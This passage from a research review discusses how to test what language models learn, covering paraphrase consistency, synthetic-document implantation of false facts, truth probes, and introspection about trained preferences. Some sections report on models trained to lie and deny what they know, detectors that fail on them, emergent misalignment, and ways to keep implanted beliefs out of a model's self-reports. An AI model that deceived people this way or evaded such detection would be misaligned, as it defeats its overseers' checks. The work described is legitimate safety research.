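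Part of the apparent inconsistency therefore came from the search, and the rest from the model. Both conditions supply passages, so the difference between them doesn't show whether reading made the answers more consistent than answering from memory would have. A researcher could test this by giving the model the same document with every wording and comparing the results with a run without any document.

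Rewording a question can change how readily a model answers it, even when the model has learned nothing new. Faghih and colleagues had models paraphrase a SimpleQA question before answering it, and report that this improved six of seven models. GPT-3.5's share of correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its share of wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined far fewer questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%, so the main change was that it guessed more often.

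### Correct definitions, incorrect use

A model can also correctly answer every rewording of "What is a slant rhyme?" and still fail to recognise a slant rhyme. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of failure. In its opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, fills in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and then correctly says that the word doesn't rhyme.

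Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen exam questions can rule out all the usual mistakes. Let f(x) be 1 if someone treats x as a valid use of a concept and 0 if not, and let f* be the correct version. A set of questions S is a keystone if any person whose f matches f* on S matches it everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if its f matches f* on S but differs from f* somewhere else. Exams designed for people are poor evidence about models because models may misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't.

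The experiment used definitions as the keystone. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and got 94.2% of the definitions right. For the concepts they had defined correctly, the models then had to classify examples, generate new ones under constraints, and edit examples to fit or not fit the concept.

The researchers also measured incoherence. They had a model write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate session whether the text was an example. An answer that contradicts what the model had meant to write counts as incoherent. Because random answers would be wrong half the time, the researchers doubled the classification and incoherence rates they published. The table gives the actual shares.

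| Model | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when generating | Wrong when editing | Contradicted itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 43% | 36% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% |

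Models misclassified about 28% of examples and failed 40% of the generation and editing tasks. The published figures double the classification rate, giving 0.55 overall, which makes classification look hardest.

These results count against testing a report of learning by asking the model to explain what it learned. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest that a good explanation can replace many test questions because it implies the ability to answer them, but a good explanation from these seven models often didn't imply that ability.

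Mancoridis and colleagues also conclude that the failures come from incoherence, meaning that a single model holds conflicting versions of the same concept. Their data support this for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek-R1 almost never contradicted itself but still misclassified about a quarter of the examples, which suggests that it had a stable idea of the concept that differed from the annotators'.

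One objection is that a definition is too weak a keystone, since a student can recite the quadratic formula without being able to use it. The researchers responded by simulating stricter keystones that also required several correct classifications. Models that passed these were only modestly more likely to answer all of ten further questions correctly. This is a strict test, though, because a model with 95% accuracy on each question would get all ten right only 60% of the time.

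Another objection is that people might fail the same tasks, since many people can define a sonnet but can't write one. The researchers reply with examples of mistakes that they think no one who understood the concept would make. But they did not give the tasks to a comparison group of people, which is a serious gap in a paper about how models differ from people. Some of the labels are also open to dispute, such as whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias.

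In a second, automatic test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, gave both correct and deliberately incorrect answers, and graded those answers in a separate session. In 31% of cases, the grade didn't match whether the answer was meant to be correct. The researchers double this rate to 0.62 and call the result a lower bound on misunderstanding, but a model can also misgrade an answer because the question it wrote was ambiguous.

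All of these models are now old, but *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports a related failure in newer ones. The models had to tell correct definitions from subtly falsified ones. In 78 cases, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both accepted a false definition that at least one model had rejected without reasoning first. One definition described a standby element that takes over after a failure, but left out that the failure has to be in the primary element. GPT-5.2 restored the missing phrase in its reasoning, then approved the definition that lacked it. It apparently knew the concept but failed to notice that the definition was incomplete.

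### The same evidence in a different order

Reordering the evidence in a question also changes its wording but keeps its content. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models a list of experimental results and asked for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true. In one test, each list had one result that strongly supported the hypothesis and nine that were neutral. The researchers put the strong result in position 1, 4, 7 or 10 and kept the others in the same order. The stated probability should be the same each time.

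They measured belief in decibans (dB), which put the odds on a logarithmic scale:

belief in dB = 10 · log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

They then subtracted the average belief for the three later positions from the belief for position 1. For Qwen3-30B answering without reasoning, the difference was +0.69 dB, so the strong result counted for more when it came first. That difference would move a probability from 50% to 54%. With reasoning, it fell to +0.20 dB. Claude Opus 5 had a small bias the other way (−0.27 dB, or about 1.5 percentage points from 50%), and GPT-5.6 Sol's −0.03 dB was indistinguishable from zero.

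So order had little average effect on these frontier models, but an average near zero can hide opposite shifts in individual cases, just as a steady benchmark score can. The 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from −0.29 to +0.23 dB, more than twice as wide as Claude Opus 5's interval from the same number of cases. Its shifts in belief therefore varied more from case to case, whether because of the order or by chance. Order can also matter a great deal when sources conflict, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol in Xiao and Yu's search experiment.

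Igoe and colleagues also paired a supporting result with an equal and opposite one. Together, the two should move a model's belief by the sum of their separate effects. GPT-5.6 Sol missed that sum by 0.26 dB, Claude Opus 5 by 1.55 dB and Qwen3-30B without reasoning by 7.54 dB. In a further test, every model except one specially trained version of Qwen3 clearly changed its belief by more than the evidence justified. If a model says that a new result has taught it a lot, the result may well justify a smaller change in belief than the model states.

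### Knowing when to search, or spotting the word "recent"

When a model searches the web, it seems to be acting on a judgement that it lacks the answer. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested this with 200 general-knowledge questions and 200 questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, which was probably not in the models' training data. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90 to 92% of the news questions and 1% of the general-knowledge questions, which looks like excellent self-knowledge.

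But 58% of the news questions contained a time cue such as "2025" or "recent", compared with one of the 200 general questions. The researchers split the news questions accordingly:

| Model | Searched, with a time cue | Searched, without a time cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% |

Wording explains only part of the apparent self-knowledge. GPT-5 mini still searched on 82% of news questions when they had no time cue. It may have been responding to other clues, such as an oddly specific price, which an outside observer could also use.

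Some sensitivity to the word "recent" is also reasonable. Grok 4 Fast and Mistral Small had instructions to search when a user wanted current information, but GPT-5 mini did not, because of a mistake in the set-up. The larger weakness is that the questions with cues were not the same questions as those without, and each model answered each one only once. A cleaner test would add "recently" to a general question and remove the date from a news question, then check whether the decision to search changes.

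### Fair rewordings and random variation

A rewording is useful only if it keeps the right answer the same, which is hard to ensure. Thakur and colleagues had one model write the rewordings and another check them against the known answer, but they did not compare these checks with human judgement. Their list of permitted changes includes removing content and adding ambiguity, either of which can easily alter a problem. In one example about the thickness of four books, the rewording turns statements into questions, and Phi-4 replies that it has too little information. The abridged version in the paper contains none of the measurements, so that reply may have been correct.

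When the researchers used different models for writing, checking and grading, the share of problems with a broken answer fell from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%. They describe this shift as within their confidence intervals, but those intervals extend at most 4.4 points either way, and the drop was as large as 11.9 points. The ranking of models hardly changed, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute numbers.

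Faghih and colleagues were stricter. They dropped rewordings that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, then had a model check that both versions asked for the same information and a separate classifier check that each version implied the other. Human reviewers of about 1,250 pairs agreed in 92 to 98% of cases that the two questions asked exactly the same thing. But if even 5% of rewordings change the meaning, a set of ten has a 40% chance of containing at least one, and a perfect model would look inconsistent on that set.

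Human checks are therefore worth the effort, particularly since an automatic checker might make the same mistake as GPT-5.2, which corrected a faulty definition without mentioning it. Elazar and colleagues mixed in sentence pairs with different meanings to confirm that their annotators were paying attention.

Who writes the rewordings also matters. *Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026) reports a score of 74 for Claude Opus 4.7 on reworded questions, but warns that the model may do better on its own style, since it drafted the rewordings. Using several writers reduces this risk. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) repeated its tests with rewordings from Claude, Gemini 3.5 Pro and GPT-5 and found the same pattern with all three.

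The remaining problem is random variation between runs. Faghih and colleagues and Thakur and colleagues avoided it by having models always choose the most probable next token. But with this method, if a model is split 51 to 49 between two answers, a trivial change can reverse its answer, and the result looks the same as a switch from strongly favoring one answer to strongly favoring the other.

Repeated runs give more information. The researcher asks each wording many times and calculates two rates. Let W be the chance that two runs of the same wording agree, averaged over wordings, and B the chance that two runs of different wordings agree. For two wordings that produce answer k with probabilities pₖ and qₖ,

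W − B = ½ Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ)²

If both wordings produce A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, W and B are both 0.58. Answers to different wordings disagree 42% of the time even though the wording has no effect. If one wording always produces A and the other produces A only 40% of the time, W is 0.76 and B is 0.40, and the difference of 0.36 is due to the wording.

W and B also help to interpret a change after study. If both rise from 0.58 to 0.90, the model has settled on an answer, right or wrong, but it was never sensitive to the wording. If W was already high and B rises towards it, wordings that used to produce different answers now produce the same one. We would expect this if the model had learned the fact, provided that the shared answer is correct and that a document about buttons doesn't produce the same rise.

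## False facts trained into a model

Researchers can only estimate how much of a real document is new to a model, but they can mostly avoid this problem by inventing the facts they teach it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) took 24 claims they had classified as false and taught them to a model one at a time. One claim was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

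A model that repeats "450°F" may have learned very little, so the researchers measured what they call belief depth, where "belief" is a name for three measurements. They measured whether the model uses the fact in tasks that only indirectly involve it (generality), whether it maintains the fact when challenged with doubts and arguments (robustness), and whether its activations for the fact resemble those for true statements.

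### Three ways to teach a fact

For each fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world where it is true. In the cake world, for example, bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract. The added detail specifies things the claim alone does not, such as whether a year would still be the same length if gravity followed a different law.

The simplest way to teach the fact is through a system prompt, the instructions a model reads before the conversation starts, which doesn't change the model's weights. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and the researchers kept the one that worked best.

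The second way is knowledge editing, a direct change to the weights. The researchers used a method called AlphaEdit, which treats one weight matrix W as a lookup table. Let k be the activations for the subject (the best temperature for baking a cake) and v the output that leads to the new answer (450°F). The method looks for a change Δ that satisfies

(W + Δ)k = v and ΔK₀ = 0

where K₀ holds activations from a large sample of Wikipedia text. The second condition protects the model's other knowledge. AlphaEdit needs short facts with a clear subject and object, so the researchers had to cut each description into single sentences, which often lost the connections between them.

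The third way is synthetic document fine-tuning. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true. The researchers then trained an adapter on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The invented documents were about 500 tokens each, which came to 20 million tokens and cost around $80 per fact. Signs of belief usually appeared with 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

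The variety of the training documents mattered here, as it did for O'Neill and colleagues' invented metal. When the researchers replaced the varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of one description, the model used the fact much less in other reasoning. Direct questions about cake temperatures would not have revealed this, because the model answered them about as well as before.

### Four grades of plausibility

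Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers sorted the facts by how hard they expected it would be to teach each one.

| Grade | Number of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the training cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
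| Event after the training cutoff | 5 | The US government dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

The cake fact counts as egregious because the model's training data presumably included many recipes that give 350°F.

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether they could predict how well each false fact could be trained into a model. Before training, they had the model rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10. Separately, they gave it a choice between the true and false versions and recorded the probability it assigned to the false one. The probabilities accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between facts on most tests, while the model's stated ratings predicted much less.

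### From a cake recipe to a repair budget

In the first test, the model answered an open question about the fact, and Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether the answer fitted the false version or the true one. The next tests related less directly to the fact. The model had to write code for a smart oven or a web page with a recipe, and advise on heat safety in commercial bakeries in response to a question that didn't mention cake temperatures. It also had to estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run.

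In these tests, prompted and document-trained models both used most of the facts at high rates in practical tasks, although they used the egregious ones less reliably. Both also applied the facts when making estimates several steps removed from them. The document-trained models also answered in line with the facts in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, even though all the documents were in English.

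Direct editing mostly failed to implant the false facts, and making more edits per fact did not help. Another of the 24 facts was that traders unconsciously prefer prices that fit the Fibonacci sequence, which the fictional Dr Elena Marconi supposedly discovered in 2018. When asked whether a finance degree should include psychology courses, the prompted and document-trained models both cited her research, but the edited model gave generic advice about behavioural finance.

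The rates behind these comparisons leave out ambiguous responses. If 30 of 100 responses clearly fit the false fact, 10 clearly fit the true one and 60 could fit either, the score is 75% rather than 30%. For events after the training cutoff, the scores also leave out refusals. The untaught model declined to answer open questions about these events 50% of the time, and the document-trained model declined 20% of the time.

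### Doubt, critique and debate

Prompted and document-trained models responded differently when challenged. In one test, the researchers told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. This lowered the document-trained models' scores only slightly but lowered the prompted models' scores substantially.

In the Kansas example, voters rejected the amendment, with 59% against. When instructed to doubt, the document-trained model still replied that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model replied that it had failed.

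In a second test, the model had to find what was false in a text that agreed with the implanted fact. The prompted model immediately corrected the Kansas result. The document-trained model objected to a detail about a six-week abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed.

Finally, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the false fact over four turns. Document-trained models mostly held their position, while prompted models often gave theirs up. The published Kansas debate is a weak test, though, because the opponent complains that a 52–48 margin is too narrow to change the law so quickly, which is no reason to think the amendment failed. In the end, the prompted model conceded that its account was "indeed problematic", but it never said that voters had rejected the amendment.

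Document training also had limits, mainly with egregiously false facts. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to critique a text that contained it. The cake fact is in the same category, so a confident "450°F" in reply to a direct question is weak evidence of how the same model would respond if asked to critique a text containing that temperature.

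The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, on six of the false facts and used four methods to make it think for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens. None of the methods consistently weakened the facts. In one response, the model reasoned for nearly 1,000 tokens, acknowledged that 350°F is common advice, and still settled on the false figure of 450°F. The model changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. This could mean that the facts were deeply ingrained, but as the researchers point out, it could also mean that nobody had trained the model to question what it knows.

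Edits to other reasoning models have been less stable. *CRANE* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, found that reasoning amplifies conflicts between an edited fact and the rest of a model's knowledge, because the model works through the contradiction. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) uses an automatic judge to look for responses where an edited model asserts the new fact, then negates it and never returns to it. A test that checked only the first assertion would count such a response as a success.

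Evidence had more effect than argument. When a simulated web search returned a full description of the true version, document-trained models gave up their false facts much more often. But a description of the false version moved the untaught model about as easily in the other direction. Both results fit Geng and colleagues' finding that models tend to adopt whatever long text is in their context.

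### Belief or pretence

A model could pass many of these tests by playing along. Slocum and colleagues checked this by telling the untaught model to pretend a fact was true. It scored well on open and multiple-choice questions, so a high score on those questions could reflect either belief or pretence. Its score dropped when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. In scenarios where a wrong answer would cause real harm, the pretending model used subtle facts and pre-cutoff events much less often than the document-trained model did.

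This is good evidence that document training does more than teach a role. It doesn't rule out every kind of role-play, since a model could also learn to stay in character when challenged. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues more broadly that checking for an implanted belief takes essentially the same methods as checking for any other belief. Researchers who know what the documents contained know what to test for, but this doesn't make the test any better.

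### What a truth probe reads

A truth probe provides a check that doesn't rely on what the model writes. It is trained to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations. Slocum and colleagues trained theirs on 200 true and false statements about ordinary things, such as whether a named airline is a company or a plant. Each statement was a two-choice question with one answer filled in. They fitted a logistic regression to the activations at the final token in layer 35, roughly the middle of the model.

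They then applied the probe to questions about the implanted facts, filling in each answer in turn. For cakes, the fact counts as implanted on a given question if

p(450°F is right) > ½ and p(350°F is right) < ½

where p is the probe's estimate. Requiring both is a sensible precaution, because a probe that rated everything as true would score zero.

On this measure, false facts taught by prompt or by documents looked true, except for the most egregious ones, and the original facts looked false. The prompted models therefore passed a test of their internal states even though they would abandon the false facts as soon as someone told them to reconsider.

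The probe may still have been right about the prompted facts. When the researchers added the instruction to doubt and applied the probe again, its readings fell more for prompted facts than for document-trained ones. With only the persuasive prompt in context, the model may have treated 450°F as the right answer until the new instruction changed that. The probe measures a belief at one moment, and beliefs with identical readings can respond very differently to later text, as the identical coin estimates did in Li and colleagues' experiments.

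It is also possible that the probe was detecting something other than truth, such as which answer the context leads the model to expect. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested truth probes on the same Llama model. Probes trained on one of five kinds of truth worked on the others but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A model that goes along with a persuasive prompt may be doing something similar. A probe trained on all the kinds of statement together did detect sycophantic lies, so the earlier failure came from the narrow training set.

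Probe results also depend on the layer and the form of the statement. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on simple facts were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 they rated true negated statements as false and false ones as true. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers. When Slocum and colleagues applied their probe to ordinary chat replies instead of two-choice questions, it often rated the false facts as true even in a model that hadn't been taught them, so high readings in that format are not evidence of learning.

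### A probe trained to find the implants

The standard probe is trained only on ordinary facts and then tested on implanted ones. A stricter test is to train a probe on implanted facts and check whether it can detect them from the model's activations. For this adversarial probe, the researchers used document training to implant 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics they had not trained it on. They trained the probe on layer 15 activations for 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic.

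The 20 implanted true facts are a well-chosen control. Without them, a probe could succeed by recognising anything the model had recently learned from synthetic documents, instead of by separating false implants from true ones.

The probe identified most of the false facts. It missed all those about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about events before it. When the researchers left the true implants out of the probe's training set, the probe identified more of the false pre-cutoff events but still often classified two as true. So document training leaves traces unrelated to truth, and a probe will use them when they are available.

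It isn't surprising that the after-cutoff facts passed, since nothing in the model's earlier training contradicted them. At least one entry on the published list of false facts is true. A gunman shot two Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, killing Melissa Hortman. For the after-cutoff facts, the result shows that the model learned something new, not that a new belief replaced an old one. The three pre-cutoff events are better evidence because the earlier training data contained the correct versions.

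Slocum and colleagues describe the facts that passed as "linearly indiscriminable" from genuine knowledge. That wording is a little strong, because one probe's failure to generalise from 59 topics doesn't prove that no direction separates those facts from genuine knowledge.

The model may still believe some of the facts the probe caught. The researchers broke the probe's direction down into more interpretable features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of many simpler components. Some features concerned false claims and conspiracy theories, as one would expect of a truth probe. Others responded to hypothetical scenarios, or to whether something was normal or unusual. The synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web text, so the probe may have detected traces of how the facts were presented in training, which the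 model could retain even if it believed them.

### Darwin and the aether

Newer work on the same Llama model conflicts with the finding that prompts change a truth probe's readings. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) prompted models to play 15 characters, including Charles Darwin, and probed their activations on claims those characters would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible aether. The models reliably played the characters, but the probe's truth scores for the characters' outdated beliefs hardly changed.

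The researchers put the probe's readings on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. They also borrowed two of Slocum and colleagues' ideas for testing behaviour. They put a false claim in the model's mouth, told it that many experts disagree, and recorded how often it defended the claim. Then they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The results for three kinds of fine-tuning on Llama 3.3 70B were:

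| Training | Shift in probe reading | Claims defended | Claims used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of the character's answers | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Character training teaches a model a written account of a character's outlook, then trains it on self-descriptions in that character. Emergent misalignment is a side effect in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model broadly malicious. The +0.28 for emergent misalignment covers false claims that deny or praise historical atrocities, while its behavioural figures cover all 13 categories of statement in the test, so the columns don't cover quite the same statements.

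The first two rows are easier to compare. Character training made the model defend its claims more than four times as often, but the probe reading moved only about an eighth of the way from false to true. If the probe fairly measures belief, a model can defend a claim and reason from it while its activations place the claim much closer to false ones than they would if the model fully accepted it. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that the probe may instead be tracking something like coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear.

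Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree about prompts. Slocum and colleagues argued in their prompts that a fact was true, while Sturgeon and colleagues described a person to imitate. The studies also placed the statements in different parts of the conversation, but Sturgeon and colleagues rescored their data using the earlier method and found little change.

The scoring may matter more. Suppose a prompt moves the probe's estimate for a false answer from 0.48 to 0.52 and for the true answer from 0.52 to 0.48. This would be a complete reversal by Slocum and colleagues' measure, but only a small change if measured by average shift. Running both kinds of prompt through both measures would show whether the prompts or the scoring matters more.

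### Denying what a model knows

Probing is harder when a model's statements contradict what it has learned. For *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hide something. Some acted on the belief that the user was a woman. One such model chose the feminine form *allée* when asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, but denied having any information about the user's gender when asked directly.

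The translation is useful evidence because French grammar forces a choice that the English sentence avoids. The researchers also read the models' chains of thought, where the belief appeared openly. They checked for beliefs because a model trained to call the sky green may have come to believe it, or learned the sentence as a reflex, in which case it isn't lying. Their survey of seven families of existing test models found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about.

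Three detectors based on activations or output probabilities reached a median balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85 on models that had only been prompted to lie. On the trained models, it fell to between 0.50 (chance) and 0.65. Another model that read the trained models' chains of thought reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

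Their models were also newer than Llama 3.3 70B, the main model in both studies of implanted beliefs. They cite one ranking that places Llama 3.3 70B below a recent reasoning model with only 2 billion parameters. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, larger models held implanted facts at least as firmly as smaller ones, but the largest open models tested had 72 billion parameters, and the most capable family tested was GPT-4.1.

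### What the models could report about their training

In one variation, Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. When asked, models readily recognised such documents as untrustworthy, but training on them still implanted the false facts almost as well as training on documents without the notice, except for egregious ones. A model's statement that it doesn't trust a source is therefore poor evidence that training on the source will leave it unchanged.

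Pretending during training did make a difference. The researchers trained a model on chats in which they labelled the fact as false and instructed the model to act as if it were true. When they removed the label and the instruction, the model no longer used the fact.

The researchers also told models trained on false facts that they had recently been fine-tuned on false information, and asked what it might be. Models trained on the documents alone could sometimes name the right topic, but they did so about as often when the researchers described the information as true. Narrow training had probably made these models more likely to mention the topic in general, rather than able to report what they had learned. They also mentioned it in answers to distantly related questions.

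Two changes to the training almost eliminated these correct guesses. The first was mixing in ordinary web pages. The second was starting every synthetic document with a fixed marker, so that the model learned to bring up the topic mainly after seeing the marker. Neither change weakened the implanted facts much. The resulting models would still defend the Kansas result in a debate, but when asked what they had recently been taught, they could almost never say.

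## Fine-tuned models asked what they were taught

Slocum and colleagues' training documents stated the false facts outright. Other researchers fine-tune a model on choices that follow a rule the training text never states, and then ask the model what the rule is. They know the right answer because they made up the rule. They can also save copies of the model during training to compare when its choices start to follow the rule with when it can first state it.

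### Learning a preference from choices

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented preferences for 100 characters, who each chose between two items of one kind. Macbeth chose between condos and Thor between refrigerators. The items differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for every attribute. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character. The training data did not include the weights.

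Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated this with open models, whose internals they could examine. They write the value of an option x to a character as

U(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ · (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the character's weight for attribute i, and the fraction rescales the attribute to run from 0 to 1. Suppose Prometheus is choosing a hotel and has a weight of 100 for room size, −50 for noise and 0 for everything else. One hotel has small, quiet rooms, with rescaled values of 0.2 and 0.1, so its utility is 100 × 0.2 − 50 × 0.1 = 15. The other has bigger rooms on a loud street, with values of 0.5 and 0.9, so its utility is 50 − 45 = 5. Prometheus takes the first hotel, and the training example records only that choice. Since the choice is equally consistent with a preference for small rooms, the model has to learn his preferences from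 many choices.

After training, the researchers measure what the model learned in two ways, in separate conversations. In one set of prompts the model makes new choices for Prometheus, and a logistic regression finds the weights p̂ that best explain them:

P(A) = σ(Σᵢ p̂ᵢ dᵢ)

P(A) is the probability that the model chooses option A, and dᵢ is the difference between the two options on attribute i after rescaling. In the other set of prompts, the model gets a pair of hotels and has to state how heavily it weighs each attribute, without choosing a hotel. These prompts don't include its earlier choices, so it can't work out the weights from those choices.

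Decision performance is the correlation between p̂ and the true weights p. Faithfulness is the correlation between p̂ and the reported weights p̃. A model that learned the wrong weights can therefore still score well on faithfulness by reporting the weights it uses.

Plunkett and colleagues' models learned the preferences well, with decision performance of 0.84 and 0.87. The table shows how closely the weights the models reported matched the weights behind their choices.

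| Reports compared with the model's choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained preferences, reports from the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained preferences, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained preferences, after further training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untrained preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Untrained preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

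The first row is the sham condition. The original models never saw the choices, and their guesses about what Macbeth values in a condo were nearly useless, so common sense can't explain the 0.54 and 0.50. For the third row, the researchers trained the models on the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The best result Plunkett and colleagues found for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

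The last two rows concern characters who did not appear in the training on choices, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. They are weaker evidence of self-knowledge because the choices a model makes for Valjean without that training presumably follow common-sense assumptions about what he would like, which another model could also report. The extra training may mostly have taught the models to use the scale from −100 to 100 sensibly.

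Correlation can also be high when the reported weights are wrong. If the true weights are 100, 0 and −50 and the model reports 100, 50 and 25, the correlation is 1, even though the model has reported a dislike as a mild liking.

### Choices first, accurate reports later

Atkinson and colleagues trained adapters for Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, using only choices, not reports. In their main run with the largest model, decision performance was 0.82 after 1,000 training steps, but faithfulness was 0.25. By step 3,000, decision performance had risen to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83.

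By step 1,000 the model had learned most of what it would learn about the characters, but its reports reflected almost none of it. The reports improved later, when the model was learning very little that was new, so a user who dated the learning by the reports would have placed it a couple of thousand steps too late.

Before any fine-tuning, every model above 0.6 billion parameters scored better than chance on faithfulness, probably because common sense guided both its choices and its reports. Training replaced the preferences behind the choices with random ones, and the reports stopped matching the choices. Models of all sizes later reached decision performance of about 0.9, but only the 32-billion-parameter model's faithfulness began to recover.

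The lag may not be general. Atkinson and colleagues picked the main run from 15 combinations of training settings by averaging decision performance and faithfulness at step 2,000, so they selected it partly for accurate reports. When they repeated the experiment with two sizes of Google's Gemma 4, again only the larger model ever combined good choices with accurate reports. But within each Gemma run, faithfulness either rose at the same time as decision performance or stayed low.

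The low score at step 1,000 also applies only to answers given without reasoning. When the researchers let the same Qwen checkpoints reason in writing before reporting, faithfulness stayed fairly high throughout training. This was a single run, and it doesn't show how the model found the answer. It may have imagined a few choices and noticed what they had in common. If so, anyone who read the reasoning could have drawn the same conclusion, and the model had no special access to its preferences.

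The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters made choices that followed the characters' preferences well, but their faithfulness ended up clearly below zero. If such a model chose hotels with big rooms, it tended to report a preference for small ones. A model with no access to its preferences should score about zero, even if it fell back on common sense, because the true weights were random and would agree with common sense as often as they contradicted it. A reliably negative score means the reports do depend on the preferences, but with the sign reversed.

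### Early and late layers

The adapter adds weights to each of the large Qwen model's 64 layers. To find out what changed between steps 1,000 and 3,000, Atkinson and colleagues deleted these weights up to a certain layer, or from that layer onwards, and measured the effects on the choices and the reports. The effects appeared 5 to 6 layers earlier at step 3,000 than at step 1,000.

They think the original model already has some machinery for putting information into words, and that the preferences have to enter the computation before that machinery runs. Layers run in order, so information the adapter adds at layer 49 can't affect what layer 40 computes for the same piece of text. If they're right, a preference added at a late layer can influence the model's final choice between A and B but come too late for the model to report it.

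The removal test only shows that two checkpoints differ. In a second test, the researchers controlled where learning happened by choosing which of Qwen3-14B's 40 layers to train. The model couldn't report its preferences accurately when they trained all the layers, but its reports became much more faithful when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. That improvement could have come from training fewer weights, so as a control they froze the early layers and trained the later ones. Faithfulness was then about zero or negative.

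This is the best evidence in the paper that location matters, because the training data and the original model were the same throughout. It also suggests that the mid-sized models may give reversed reports partly because they hold their preferences only in later layers, which seem to produce reversed reports in the 14-billion-parameter model too. Atkinson and colleagues call this explanation speculative, and it doesn't show why a preference held in later layers would be reported in reverse.

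This is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on reports of learning. Two developers could teach the same model the same preferences and get similar choices, but only one would end up with a model that could say what it had learned, because of a setting that neither would connect with self-knowledge.

### Attribution similarity

If a report is grounded, the preferences that produce the model's choices should also produce its report. Atkinson and colleagues based a measurement on this idea that doesn't require judging whether the report is right.

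They used the adapters from steps 1,000 and 3,000 as fixed starting points. On top of each, they trained a much smaller adapter for one new character, using the same choices for both. They kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well (decision performance of at least 0.9) but only the model built on the step-3,000 adapter reported well (faithfulness above 0.9, compared with below 0.3 for the other model).

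Next they estimated how much each component of the small adapter contributes to a task. They turned the adapter up from zero to full strength in K = 7 steps and calculated, for each component,

a = (1/K) Σₖ δₖ · gₖ

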